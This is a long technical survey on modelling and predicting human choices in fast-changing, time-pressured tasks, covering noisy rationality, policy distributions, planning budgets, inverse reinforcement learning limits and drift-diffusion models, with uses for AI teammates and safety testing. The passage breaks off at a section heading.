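# Predicting human decisions in fast-changing tasks: the problem for AI teammates and safety tests

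## What it means to predict a person in a fast-changing task

Predicting human behaviour means estimating what a person will do next and how certain that estimate is. Much of the classical research concerns choices that don't change while the person decides, such as a pair of gambles printed on a page. Prediction is harder when a person must act in a changing situation with little time. This harder case matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI agent that shares a task with a person has to anticipate that person's actions, and because many safety tests for machines rely on an assumption about what a human would do.

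A dynamic task is one whose situation keeps changing while the person decides, partly because of earlier actions. For example, two cooks are working in a small kitchen. One is chopping, the other is coming through with a hot pan, and a pot is about to boil over whether or not either of them has decided what to do. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) lists four features that the psychologist Ward Edwards gave such tasks: reaching the goal takes a series of decisions, earlier decisions constrain later ones, the state of the problem changes (by itself or through the decision-maker's actions), and the decisions happen in real time. In a passage reprinted in *Complex Problem Solving*, Edwards attributed the difficulty to "an environment which changes while you collect information about it".

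Time pressure is a limit the task sets on decision time, so that waiting worsens the outcome or is impossible. It differs from stress, which is a state of the person. A practised cook with two seconds left to act may feel no stress. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, a set of planning guidelines for mixed teams, also treats time pressure, stress and the timing of decisions as three separate mechanisms.

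A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. When a full pot is on the stove, a cook's policy might give a 70% probability to stepping left for the plates and 30% to stepping right for the sink. A human model is any formal or learned rule that predicts what a person will do. It can be an equation with one adjustable number or a neural network trained on millions of recorded choices. A human proxy is a program that plays the part of the person so that an AI agent can train or be tested against it.

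### Two uses of a human model

Suppose one of the cooks is a robot. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) divides the robot's problem into two steps, predicting what its partner will do and then choosing actions that move the team towards its goal. Learning this by trial and error can take far more rounds of practice than any human cook would sit through, so developers let the robot practise with a human proxy, a model that stands in for the human cook. For this purpose, a proxy is good if the robot that trained with it later works well with real cooks, even if the proxy gets many details of human behaviour wrong.

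A safety test places different demands on the human model. If the robot bumps into someone while carrying the hot pan, a tester may ask whether a careful human cook would have avoided the collision. The human model then serves as a benchmark, as a simulated driver (a reference driver model) does in tests of automated vehicles. A test may also assume a human response, for instance that the cook steps back within a second of a warning beep. The robot can look safer than it is if the benchmark cook reacts too slowly or the assumed cook reacts too quickly. The robot can't correct either error by learning, because the error is in the criterion for passing the test.

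### Why errors cost more between partners than between opponents

AI programs have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games after practising only with other AI programs, often past versions of themselves. So why would an AI need a human model? *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) answers with two tiny games. In both, the AI goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the AI plans its move assuming the human will play perfectly.

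In the competitive game, the AI tries to get a high score and the human tries to keep that score low. The AI goes right, where perfect human play would leave it with 3, but the human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The AI goes left because the best outcome there is 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

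An AI that assumes a perfect opponent has already planned for the worst case, so a human error can only help it. If it instead assumes a perfect partner, its plan relies on the best case, and any error by the human can only hurt. A human model is therefore useful in the cooperative game, where correctly predicting the human's mistake would have changed the AI's first move.

The games show the direction of the effect but not its size, because the AI gets no second move, while in a real kitchen there is usually time to recover from a partner's mistake. Carroll and colleagues then measured the loss in a cooking video game, with simulated and human partners.

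### Why people are hard to predict

At least five things stand in the way of a good human model:

- People choose differently in identical situations. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants who faced the same risky choice a second time repeated their answer in 70.8% of cases, though the researchers had picked choices on which they were close to indifferent.
- Attention and intentions are invisible, so that even when an agent can observe the whole environment, a partner's way of working comes to light only over a run of actions, as *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) points out.
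- People differ from one another, and when Fox and colleagues compared several computer models of decision-making, they often found more variation between individual people than between the models.
- People adapt to the machine: participants paired with a stubborn AI cook, Carroll and colleagues noticed, learned its habits and kept out of its way.
- Dangerous moments are rare in the data, a problem that *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) puts at the root of the safety challenge for self-driving cars, and Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, add that the available recordings often contain only typical behaviour.

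Dynamic tasks make most of these problems worse. An experimenter can show someone the same gamble twice but can't recreate the same half-second in a kitchen, so when a person acts differently, it is hard to tell whether they are being inconsistent or the situation is slightly different.

### How researchers score a prediction

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the person took the action that the model rated most likely. If the cook goes left 70% of the time in identical situations, and nothing observable indicates which way they will go, the highest average accuracy any predictor can reach is 70%. Predicting left every time achieves this, but a proxy built on that predictor would imitate the cook poorly because it would never go right.

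Log loss measures part of what accuracy misses. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the person took, averaged over all cases, and lower is better. Suppose the cook goes left 70% of the time, and one model gives left a probability of 70% while another gives it 99%. Both predict left every time, so both score 70% on accuracy. With natural logarithms, the 70% model has an average log loss of 0.61 and the 99% model 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. The 99% model scores so badly because it gives right a probability of only 1%, and the cook goes right three times in ten. A robot that relied on that model would walk into the cook on those occasions.

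What counts as a good score therefore depends on the task. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed measuring a model by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest possible error)

They estimated the lowest possible error with a lookup table that predicts, for each situation, the most common response in a large set of earlier responses. One of their data sets recorded first-time play in 359 games with three actions each. Random guessing was wrong 66% of the time, a leading model of strategic thinking 49%, and the lookup table 41%, so the model achieved 68% of the achievable improvement over random guessing. Because these figures pool many people, part of the table's 41% error comes from disagreement between players, and a model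 with data on the individual player might predict some of it.

The ceiling on how accurately a person's choices can be predicted depends on the model's inputs as well as on the person. In *Otter* (2026), a model of human moves in online chess gained 5.24 percentage points of accuracy when it received the last 20 moves as well as the current position, and a further 2.38 points from the time control and the clock. The language model in *Centaur* (2024), trained on choices from psychological experiments, even beat the ceiling that its developers had estimated. The estimate had missed patterns across a participant's successive choices, which the model could use. Choices may look random only because the model lacks an input, and this is hard to rule out. In *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), some choices stayed less predictable than others even for neural networks that were given the participant's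 identity, but the paper does not claim that the remaining unpredictability is truly random.

Where no lookup table is possible, researchers can use a strong neural network to estimate the ceiling. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained language models of different sizes on 160 psychological experiments. For new participants in familiar experiments, eight comparable models had log losses between 0.509 and 0.537, a narrow range that suggests they were near the ceiling. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the same models' losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Oh and Gobet conclude that such an estimate is trustworthy only for the kinds of task in the training data, which seriously limits its use for studying emergencies.

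Averages can also hide the moments that matter most. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a leading chess model, discarded moves made after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds, because such moves are noisier. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) kept them and compared two near-identical networks, one trained with access to the clock and one without. Over about 1.5 million positions, access to the clock raised accuracy by only 0.73 points (from 55.46% to 56.19%). In the 3% of positions where the player had less than a twentieth of the starting time left, it raised accuracy by 2.45 points. In a sample of these positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the network with the clock 11.4%, and the network without it 9.5%. A model that ignores time pressure therefore underestimates how often people blunder when they are under the most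 strain.

### From one step to many

All these scores test a model one step at a time. After each prediction, the researcher gives the model the true next situation, so a mistake lowers the score for that step without affecting later steps. A human proxy must instead respond to the situations its own actions produce. One-step accuracy is a weak guide to this closed-loop behaviour.

Some of the gap follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 20 steps right in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the general form. With error probability ε per step, the chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. Under the pessimistic assumption that the model gets every step wrong after its first error, a model with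 95% accuracy per step would average nearly 8 errors over 20 steps, whereas a one-step score would count one on average.

Neither assumption holds exactly. Errors tend to bunch in difficult moments, which makes a clean run likelier than 36% and a bad run worse. Many errors are also harmless. But behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions situation by situation, can do worse than the arithmetic suggests. A cloned cook that steps slightly too far may end up where no recorded cook ever stood, so it has no example to copy and is more likely to err again. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case no learner can prevent the loss from growing with the square of the number of steps, even if it can query the expert during practice. Giving the learner advance information about how each action changes the situation slows this growth.

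A model can also predict well for the wrong reason. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a person who chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays better until the odds reverse without warning. A rule that predicts the same choice as last time does well and misses only the switch. But if the rule makes the choices itself, it switches at random or not at all, regardless of what the machines pay. The paper found that the Centaur model similarly predicted people's next choices accurately but departed systematically from human behaviour when it generated its own. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) also warns that a model can score well on log loss by capturing predictable repetition without reproducing how people behave.

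This problem appeared early in driving research. In an experiment from *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), two models predicted recorded steering about equally well, yet one crashed in every simulated trial and the other completed most of them. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict the movements of surrounding traffic for a self-driving car. With the more sophisticated of two route planners, the model that ranked fifth on one-shot accuracy produced the best driving score, 0.850 compared with 0.837 for the most accurate model. A gap that small over 50 scenes could be due to chance, but the extra accuracy did not visibly improve the driving. The simulations closed the loop only for the self-driving car, because the other cars followed their recorded paths and never reacted to it.

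Over longer stretches, it is better to compare how often the two cooks collide, how long one waits for the other, and how late they notice the pot than to look for exact matches. Even a perfect copy of the 70/30 cook, choosing independently, would agree with the original on only 58% of steps.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
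| Theory | What follows if people choose by a certain rule, and how fast errors can grow | Whether people choose by that rule |
| Laboratory experiments | How choices change when only the time limit, or some other single factor, changes | Whether the effect survives in richer tasks |
| Recorded behaviour | What people did without an experimenter steering them, and how well a model predicts it | How they would have responded to a machine that acted differently |
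| Simulated partners | How many AI agents compare under identical conditions | Whether the human proxy resembles a person where it counts |
| Trials with people | Whether a team does better with one agent than another, and how people adapt | What happens in rare emergencies with real stakes |
| Crash and near-crash data | How people responded when the danger was real | What they saw and intended, and how the event would have ended with another response |

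## Formal models of imperfect choice and their limits

A common way to model an imperfect decision-maker is to work out what a perfect one would do and then add errors. These models differ mainly in the source of the errors, which may be chance, habit, planning that stops too early, or reliance on a few remembered cases. The source matters because two models can predict that a cook will step the wrong way equally often but give different odds that the cook will repeat a particular mistake.

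### Noisy rationality

Noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, is the assumption that people choose better actions more often, with random errors. The usual rule makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, including the rewards that come later. The number β sets how closely choices follow the values. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best one.

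Suppose stepping left is worth 10 to a cook and stepping right is worth 8. With two actions, only the difference in value matters, and the probability of stepping left is 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)). A β of 1 gives 88%, and a β of 0.25, which describes a more careless cook, gives 62%. If stepping right were worth only 2, the careless cook would also step left 88% of the time, so under this rule an error is less likely when it loses more value.

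The rule needs only one number for the person, and it works in a new kitchen without any recordings, provided the modeller knows what the cook is trying to achieve. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) cite a result that the rule is the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent between actions and has limited energy to spend on finding out which are good. In that reading, β reflects the energy available. But β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the values. If a game doubles all its points, the same behaviour corresponds to half the β, so a β fitted in one task doesn't carry over directly to another.

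### Errors that repeat

With a β of 1, the cook steps right by mistake 12% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.12¹⁰, which is less than one in a billion. But a cook with a habit of stepping right will do it every time. The rule handles this kind of systematic error badly, because after ten steps to the right it still gives left a probability of 88%.

Refitting β doesn't solve the problem. The best-fitting non-negative β for ten straight errors is zero, which predicts that the cook chooses at random. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace the failure to the structure of the rule. Once the goal and β are fixed, the probability of the next action depends only on the current situation, not on earlier actions. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better, and noisy rationality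 still predicts route B on the fifth day.

Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions or paths. It works in four steps:

1. Score each possible policy π by J(π), the total reward that someone following it could expect.
2. Give each policy a starting probability proportional to exp(β × J(π)).
3. After each observed action, use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of policies that made the action likely and lower the rest.
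4. Predict the next action by averaging the policies' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

In a toy version with only two policies, one favours left and the other favours right, and each takes its favoured side 90% of the time. The left policy averages 9.8 points per decision and the right policy 8.2. With a β of 1 and the average for one decision as the score, the right policy starts with a probability of 17%. Observing one step to the right raises this to 65%, and a second raises it to 94%. The predicted probability of a third step to the right is then 85%. Under this model, the probability of ten steps to the right in a row is about 6%, compared with less than one in a billion under noisy rationality.

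A real task has too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network that takes the current situation and 1,000 random numbers as input, with each set of numbers producing a different policy. Training favoured policies that scored well and differed from one another. The researchers then sampled 50,000 policies, used each to play a game, and trained a second network to predict the next action in a game from everything that had happened so far. This method required knowledge of the goal but no human data.

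They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues had used. Noisy rationality predicted no better than random guessing in all three kitchens. The policy distribution came close to the log loss of a behaviour cloning model trained on other recordings from the same kitchens, and it adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes.

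This result somewhat overstates how well the policy distribution performs, because players stood still at most time steps. Even a version without information about the goal scored well by predicting that they would do nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those steps, noisy rationality looked better than before, though the policy distribution and the cloned model still beat it. The policy distribution also predicted the right action slightly less often than the cloned model did.

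The evidence on teamwork comes only from simulation. AI cooks trained with the policy distribution worked better with a cloned human proxy than those trained with noisy rationality, and their scores approached those of cooks trained with a cloned model. Giving the AI cook a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference, although the model's main idea is that those actions are useful. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train. The model may also predict very poor players badly, because it starts by giving very low-scoring policies so little probability.

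### Errors that depend on the situation

A cook who is reliable on a quiet evening may be erratic when three pots boil at once. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single β with a function β(s), which can be high in familiar situations and low in confusing ones. If β falls from 1 to 0.25 when the pots boil, the cook's chance of taking the better step falls from 88% to 62%. β(s) is a natural way to model time pressure if the situation s includes the remaining time.

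This extra freedom makes skill hard to separate from preference, because the formula multiplies β(s) by the value at stake. A cook who is careless at the sink can make the same choices as one who doesn't care what happens there. Lerner addresses this by fitting several people at once, assuming that they share a goal but differ in skill. The method recovered the right numbers from artificial agents that followed the model in a small grid world. Lerner did not run the planned comparisons on human data, so it is unknown whether this version of β(s) predicts people better than a constant.

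### Planning that stops early

Even with a flexible β, noisy rationality models the probability of an action as depending on how good it is, not how hard that is to discover. Two routes through a kitchen might save the same ten seconds, one obvious and the other visible only to someone who thinks five moves ahead. The model treats them as equally likely, but most people will find the obvious route more often.

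In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) model the effort of planning by estimating how long a person planned. According to MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, they drew on studies in which chess players spent less time on simple moves and stronger players planned for longer in difficult matches.

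The method uses a planning algorithm that can stop at any point and still return an answer. The modeller runs it and notes which action it would choose after one step of planning, after two, and so on. The modeller then compares these choices with the person's actions to find which stopping points fit that person best. One long run includes all the shorter ones, so testing many stopping points takes little more computation than testing only the latest.

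A planning budget also explains why some errors repeat. A player who looks only two moves ahead will miss the same three-move trap every time. But the model samples a new budget for each decision, so errors repeat only to the extent that the person's planning depth stays steady.

Jacob and colleagues ran three tests:

- **Mazes.** The budget model predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality. The travellers were artificial agents that planned exactly as the budget model assumes, so the test shows that the method can recover budgets when its assumptions are true.
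- **Language.** In 948 recorded games, one person described a colour and another had to pick it out of three. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would understand the words. With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and noisy rationality 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the budget model did worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.
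- **Chess.** With players grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.17% of human moves. A rival that adjusted how far the search relied on first impressions predicted 43.77%, and imitation without any search 42.06%.

The large gain therefore appears only with artificial agents, and the gains with human data are small or absent. The chess budgets are still informative, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. People with more time played as if they had planned further. But a step of computer search isn't equivalent to a second of human thought, and the model doesn't predict when a person will act. Evidence accumulation models, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary that triggers a response, predict both the choice and its timing.

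### Choices from remembered cases

In the models above, the value of each action comes from the task itself, but a newcomer to a kitchen has to learn those values. Instance-based learning is a theory of how people learn them from remembered cases. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) used it to build AI partners.

Each memory holds a situation, an action and the outcome that followed. The person values an action at the weighted average of its remembered outcomes:

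V(a) = Σ Pᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the outcome in memory i and Pᵢ is the weight of that memory. Cases that are recent, frequent or similar to the current one get more weight, and the weight of a memory fades as a power of its age. Random noise makes recall imperfect.

Suppose a cook took the left-hand route one round ago and earned 2 points, and took it four rounds ago in a similar situation and earned 10. With the standard settings and the noise switched off, the recent memory gets 88% of the weight, so the cook values the route at about 3 instead of the plain average of 6. If the cook then avoids the route for five rounds, the ages of the two memories become proportionally closer and the estimate recovers to about 4.9. A single bad experience can therefore make the cook avoid the route for several rounds and then return to it without any new information about it, a change that a fixed policy can't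 reproduce.

To coordinate, a cook must also predict what the other cook will do. Theories of reasoning levels classify players by how deeply they reason about a partner. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 partner, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 partner. Seow and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that learn. Their level-1 agent remembers which of its own choices worked well and ignores its partner. Their level-2 agent uses a level-1 model of its partner to predict the partner's choice, then picks the action that best complements it.

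The test was a rescue game in which a medic and a firefighter each chose one of two rooms at the same time, over 90 rounds. In a third of the rounds the team did best by splitting up, in another third by going together, and in the rest one room was the right choice for both. When the researchers paired artificial agents, teams of one level-1 agent and one level-2 agent did best, especially in rounds that called for splitting up.

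The level-2 agent's advantage disappeared when it was paired with people. Seow and colleagues recruited 240 participants and analysed data from 194. On a scale where 1 is the best possible payoff, teams with a level-2 agent averaged 0.64 and teams with a level-1 agent averaged 0.65, compared with 0.54 for a random partner and 0.86 for an optimal one. The design should have favoured the level-2 agent, because the researchers hid the partner's choices to keep participants at level 1.

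The likely reason is poor prediction. The level-2 agent's model of its partner matched at most 65% of the partner's choices, while guessing between two rooms would match 50%. After the researchers fitted five settings to each participant, the match reached 80% by the fifth block of three rounds. That figure is optimistic because they scored the model on choices they had also used to fit it. In a simulated replay of the recorded choices, level-2 agents with fitted models gained an advantage in the rounds that called for splitting up. But the recorded choices couldn't change in response to the agents' behavior, so the benefit for a live team remains untested.

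People may also form beliefs about what the machine is trying to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) extends reasoning levels to include these beliefs, on the grounds that people adjust their behaviour to what they think an AI partner intends. If a robot moves towards the stove to turn off the heat, the cook may think it is about to carry a hot pan and step aside. Predicting what the cook will do then requires a model of how the cook interprets the robot's movements.

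### What a person wants and how a person errs

A game's scoring rules define the goal, but an observer in a real kitchen may have to infer the cook's goal from what the cook does. Researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an irrational agent's goal cannot be identified from its behaviour alone.

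One formal model represents a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives the worth of each action in each situation. The planner p contains all the person's skills and biases, and turns the reward function into a policy, π = p(R). The observer sees the policy and wants to recover the reward function.

A cook who always steps right may want to go right and choose well, want to go left and get it wrong every time, or have no preference and go right by rote. All three accounts fit the behaviour perfectly. The same kinds of account also fit a policy that covers every possible situation, so watching for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the complete policy from the start, and the observer still can't tell which account is right.

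When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they give two reasons why choosing the simplest explanation fails here.

We can reverse both parts of any explanation of the cook's behaviour, the goal and the planner that turns it into actions. The cook now wants the opposite, and the new planner picks whatever the old one would have picked for the opposite of the goal it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is unchanged, and the program is only a few instructions longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its exact opposite.

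The other argument concerns empty explanations, such as the claim that people want to do exactly what they do. Any program that contains a planner and a reward function can generate the policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few more instructions turn that policy into an empty explanation. So empty explanations are always about as short as the shortest explanation of any kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation, one that matches human judgements about what counts as a mistake, is longer than the empty ones. They argue that it would have to specify the size of every bias, and that people disagree across cultures, and sometimes with themselves, about which choices are mistakes. This part is weaker, because a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. But the reversal argument doesn't depend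 on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone won't identify a person's goal.

A model can still predict what the cook will do, since all the rival explanations predict the same behaviour. But they call for different help from a robot. If the cook steps right by mistake, the robot should point out the left-hand route, and if the cook wants to go right, it should keep the right-hand side clear. With no assumption about the planner, whatever the robot does, some goal that fits the cook's behaviour would make the robot's loss at least half of the worst possible.

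### How far a wrong model distorts the goal

In practice, observers assume a planner, usually a noisily rational one, and accept that it is partly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in that assumption can distort the inferred reward.

The first, discouraging result is that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person's choices can cause a large error in the inferred goal. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any set of recorded actions, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities stay arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half of the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere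 else, and a real person is unlikely to deviate from a model in that way.

Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove a much better result:

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the extra log loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the person's true ones. It is 0.78 for the 70/30 cook and the model that gives left a probability of 99%. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities of actions depend on the goal, and if c is small, the bound is not very informative.

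The condition, strong log-concavity, means roughly that if an action loses appeal as a goal grows stronger, strengthening the goal further never makes the action appealing again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become tastier. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this seemingly safe assumption.

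Their experiments agree with the optimistic result. In grid worlds and a simulated lunar landing, they gave artificial people a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence in their control over events, and small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred goal. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to the human one, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. However, the "human" in this comparison was a single policy cloned from all ten players, so we can learn little from the test about differences between individuals.

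Hong and colleagues' result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Hong and colleagues assume that one goal fits the data best under the true human model. They show that improving a roughly correct model of human error helps an observer infer the goal, but they leave open how the observer would know that the model is roughly correct.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error in the human model, while noisy rationality tolerates many kinds. This makes sense because a perfect chooser never slips, so a single slip would rule out the person's true goal. Under noisy rationality, a slip is only weak evidence against that goal.

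Assuming noisy rationality works less well when people's errors are systematic. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), observers who wrongly made this assumption inferred a person's goals far less accurately than observers who knew the person's biases. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further away. An observer who assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one.

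### Extra assumptions and extra data

The proposed solutions all rely on something besides the observed behaviour, such as a specific theory of how people plan. Cundy and Filan assume that people combine familiar routines, such as taking a taxi or walking, instead of weighing every possible movement. Someone who takes a taxi across town may never have considered borrowing a friend's bicycle, so an observer shouldn't conclude that this person strongly prefers taxis. With this assumption, Cundy and Filan predicted the goals of human players in Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia pages through their links, much more accurately than with standard noisy rationality. But the method requires a lot of computation because the number of routine combinations that could explain a path grows exponentially, which is a problem for an agent that has to react within a second.

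Another way is to learn how people err from data in which their goal is already known, then apply the result where the goal is unknown. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that an early attempt by Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties. The method also assumes that people err in the same way in both settings, which is doubtful if one is calm and the other is an emergency. Watching the same person in several environments can also rule out some goals, but only if the observer first assumes a planner.

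An observer could ask the cook. If the cook steps right and says "wrong way", the remark most naturally means that the step was a mistake. Treating it as evidence, however, assumes that people report their own mistakes fairly accurately, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's judgements of their own values shifted with the order of the questions. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions define what counts as a mistake and cannot be inferred from any amount of observed behaviour. They hope that a few modest ones will be enough, since people often agree about when someone else has made an error.

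Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the goal inferred from it becomes unreliable. They expect every model of human behaviour to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### What theory can establish about real people

Theory can show that some inferences are impossible however much behaviour an observer records. But researchers have to test whether a cook's choices satisfy the condition that Hong and colleagues need, and measure the cook's β, planning budget and rate of forgetting.

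None of these models by itself predicts how people's choices change when they have less time to decide. A hurried cook might make more random errors, plan fewer steps ahead or fall back on a habit, and each could raise the number of mistakes by the same amount. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary the time limit on the same task and look at which mistakes people make, whether they repeat them and how long they take to respond.

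## Laboratory experiments on choice under time pressure

In laboratory experiments on time pressure, the computer records both what the person chose and how long each response took. Response times matter because a person who hurries can make the same number of mistakes as a person with a poor view of the situation.

### The drift-diffusion model

The standard model of quick choices between two options is the drift-diffusion model, the best-known evidence accumulation model. Suppose a cook sees a colleague coming through with a hot pan and has to judge whether the colleague will pass on the left or the right. Each moment brings a little evidence, some of it misleading. The model adds this evidence up in a running total D, which changes over a short time dt by

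dD = v dt + σ dW

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer. The term σ dW is random noise, and σ sets its size. The cook decides when the total evidence reaches one of two boundaries, +a for the correct answer or −a for the wrong one. A cautious person has a large a and waits for more evidence.

The total usually starts at zero, midway between the boundaries. A cook who expects people to pass on the left may start closer to the boundary for that answer and so need less evidence to choose it. The model also includes a non-decision time, which *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) describes as the time for processes such as taking in the scene and carrying out the movement. The response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time.

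Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give general formulas for errors and decision times. For a start midway between the boundaries, they reduce to:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va / σ²))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va / σ²)

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With σ set to 1, three cooks might look like this:

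| Cook | Drift v | Boundary a | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a clear view | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Hasty, with a clear view | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| Careful, with a poor view | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |

The hasty cook and the cook with a poor view are equally accurate, so an observer can't tell them apart from their choices alone, but their decision times differ by a factor of four. The difference matters for a robot designed to help, because the hasty cook would benefit from slowing down and the other cook from a clearer signal about where the colleague is going.

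The accuracy formula has the same form as the noisy rationality formula. If the drift is k times the difference in value between the two options, the formulas match when β = 2ka / σ². β is then proportional to the boundary a, so a person who halves the boundary to save time also halves β. On this account, a β fitted to unhurried choices will overestimate how well the same person chooses in a hurry.

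The model also explains the speed-accuracy trade-off, in which faster decisions tend to be less accurate. For the careful cook with a clear view, raising the boundary from 0.5 to 1 improves accuracy by 15 percentage points and lengthens the decision by about half a second. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 10 more points and almost 1.2 seconds. If the pan arrives in one second, this second increase is useless because the added time alone is longer than that.

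### Urgency and falling boundaries

If the boundaries are fixed and the evidence is balanced, the total can stay between them for a long time, which is a problem when a deadline is near. Many modellers therefore lower the boundary as time passes, so that the person settles for weaker evidence. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (a 2024 paper on how people form values) uses a boundary that stays constant for a while and then shrinks exponentially.

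Suppose the boundary stays at 1 for the first half-second and then shrinks exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, reaching 0.61 after one second and 0.22 after two. With a drift of 1, decisions in the first half-second are right 88% of the time, those at one second 77%, and those at two seconds 61%. Wrong decisions therefore tend to take longer than right ones. With a fixed boundary, a constant drift and a midway start, both would take equally long on average. Without the falling boundary, the model could not explain why people usually chose faster when the choice agreed with their own earlier ratings of the items.

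A model can instead keep the boundary fixed and multiply the evidence by an urgency signal that grows with time, which has a similar effect. Bontje and colleagues caution that a falling boundary represents the urgency a person may feel and doesn't measure time pressure itself.

In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) tested whether hurrying changes only the boundary and a poor view changes only the drift. Twenty people each made 5,000 judgements about which way a striped patch was tilted, under combinations of five levels of speed pressure and five levels of contrast. On average, wrong answers came 38 milliseconds faster than right ones under fairly strong pressure, but 51 milliseconds slower with no pressure. The main analysis left out five people who didn't speed up enough in the fastest condition, but including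 them gave very similar results.

A model in which pressure moved only the boundary couldn't reproduce this pattern. When Rafiei and Rahnev let every parameter vary, speed pressure shifted all of them and the fit was still imperfect. A falling boundary wouldn't be enough by itself either, because it can explain slow mistakes but not fast ones. Response times help to distinguish haste from poor evidence, but less clearly in real people than in the three imaginary cooks.

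### Hurried people repeat themselves

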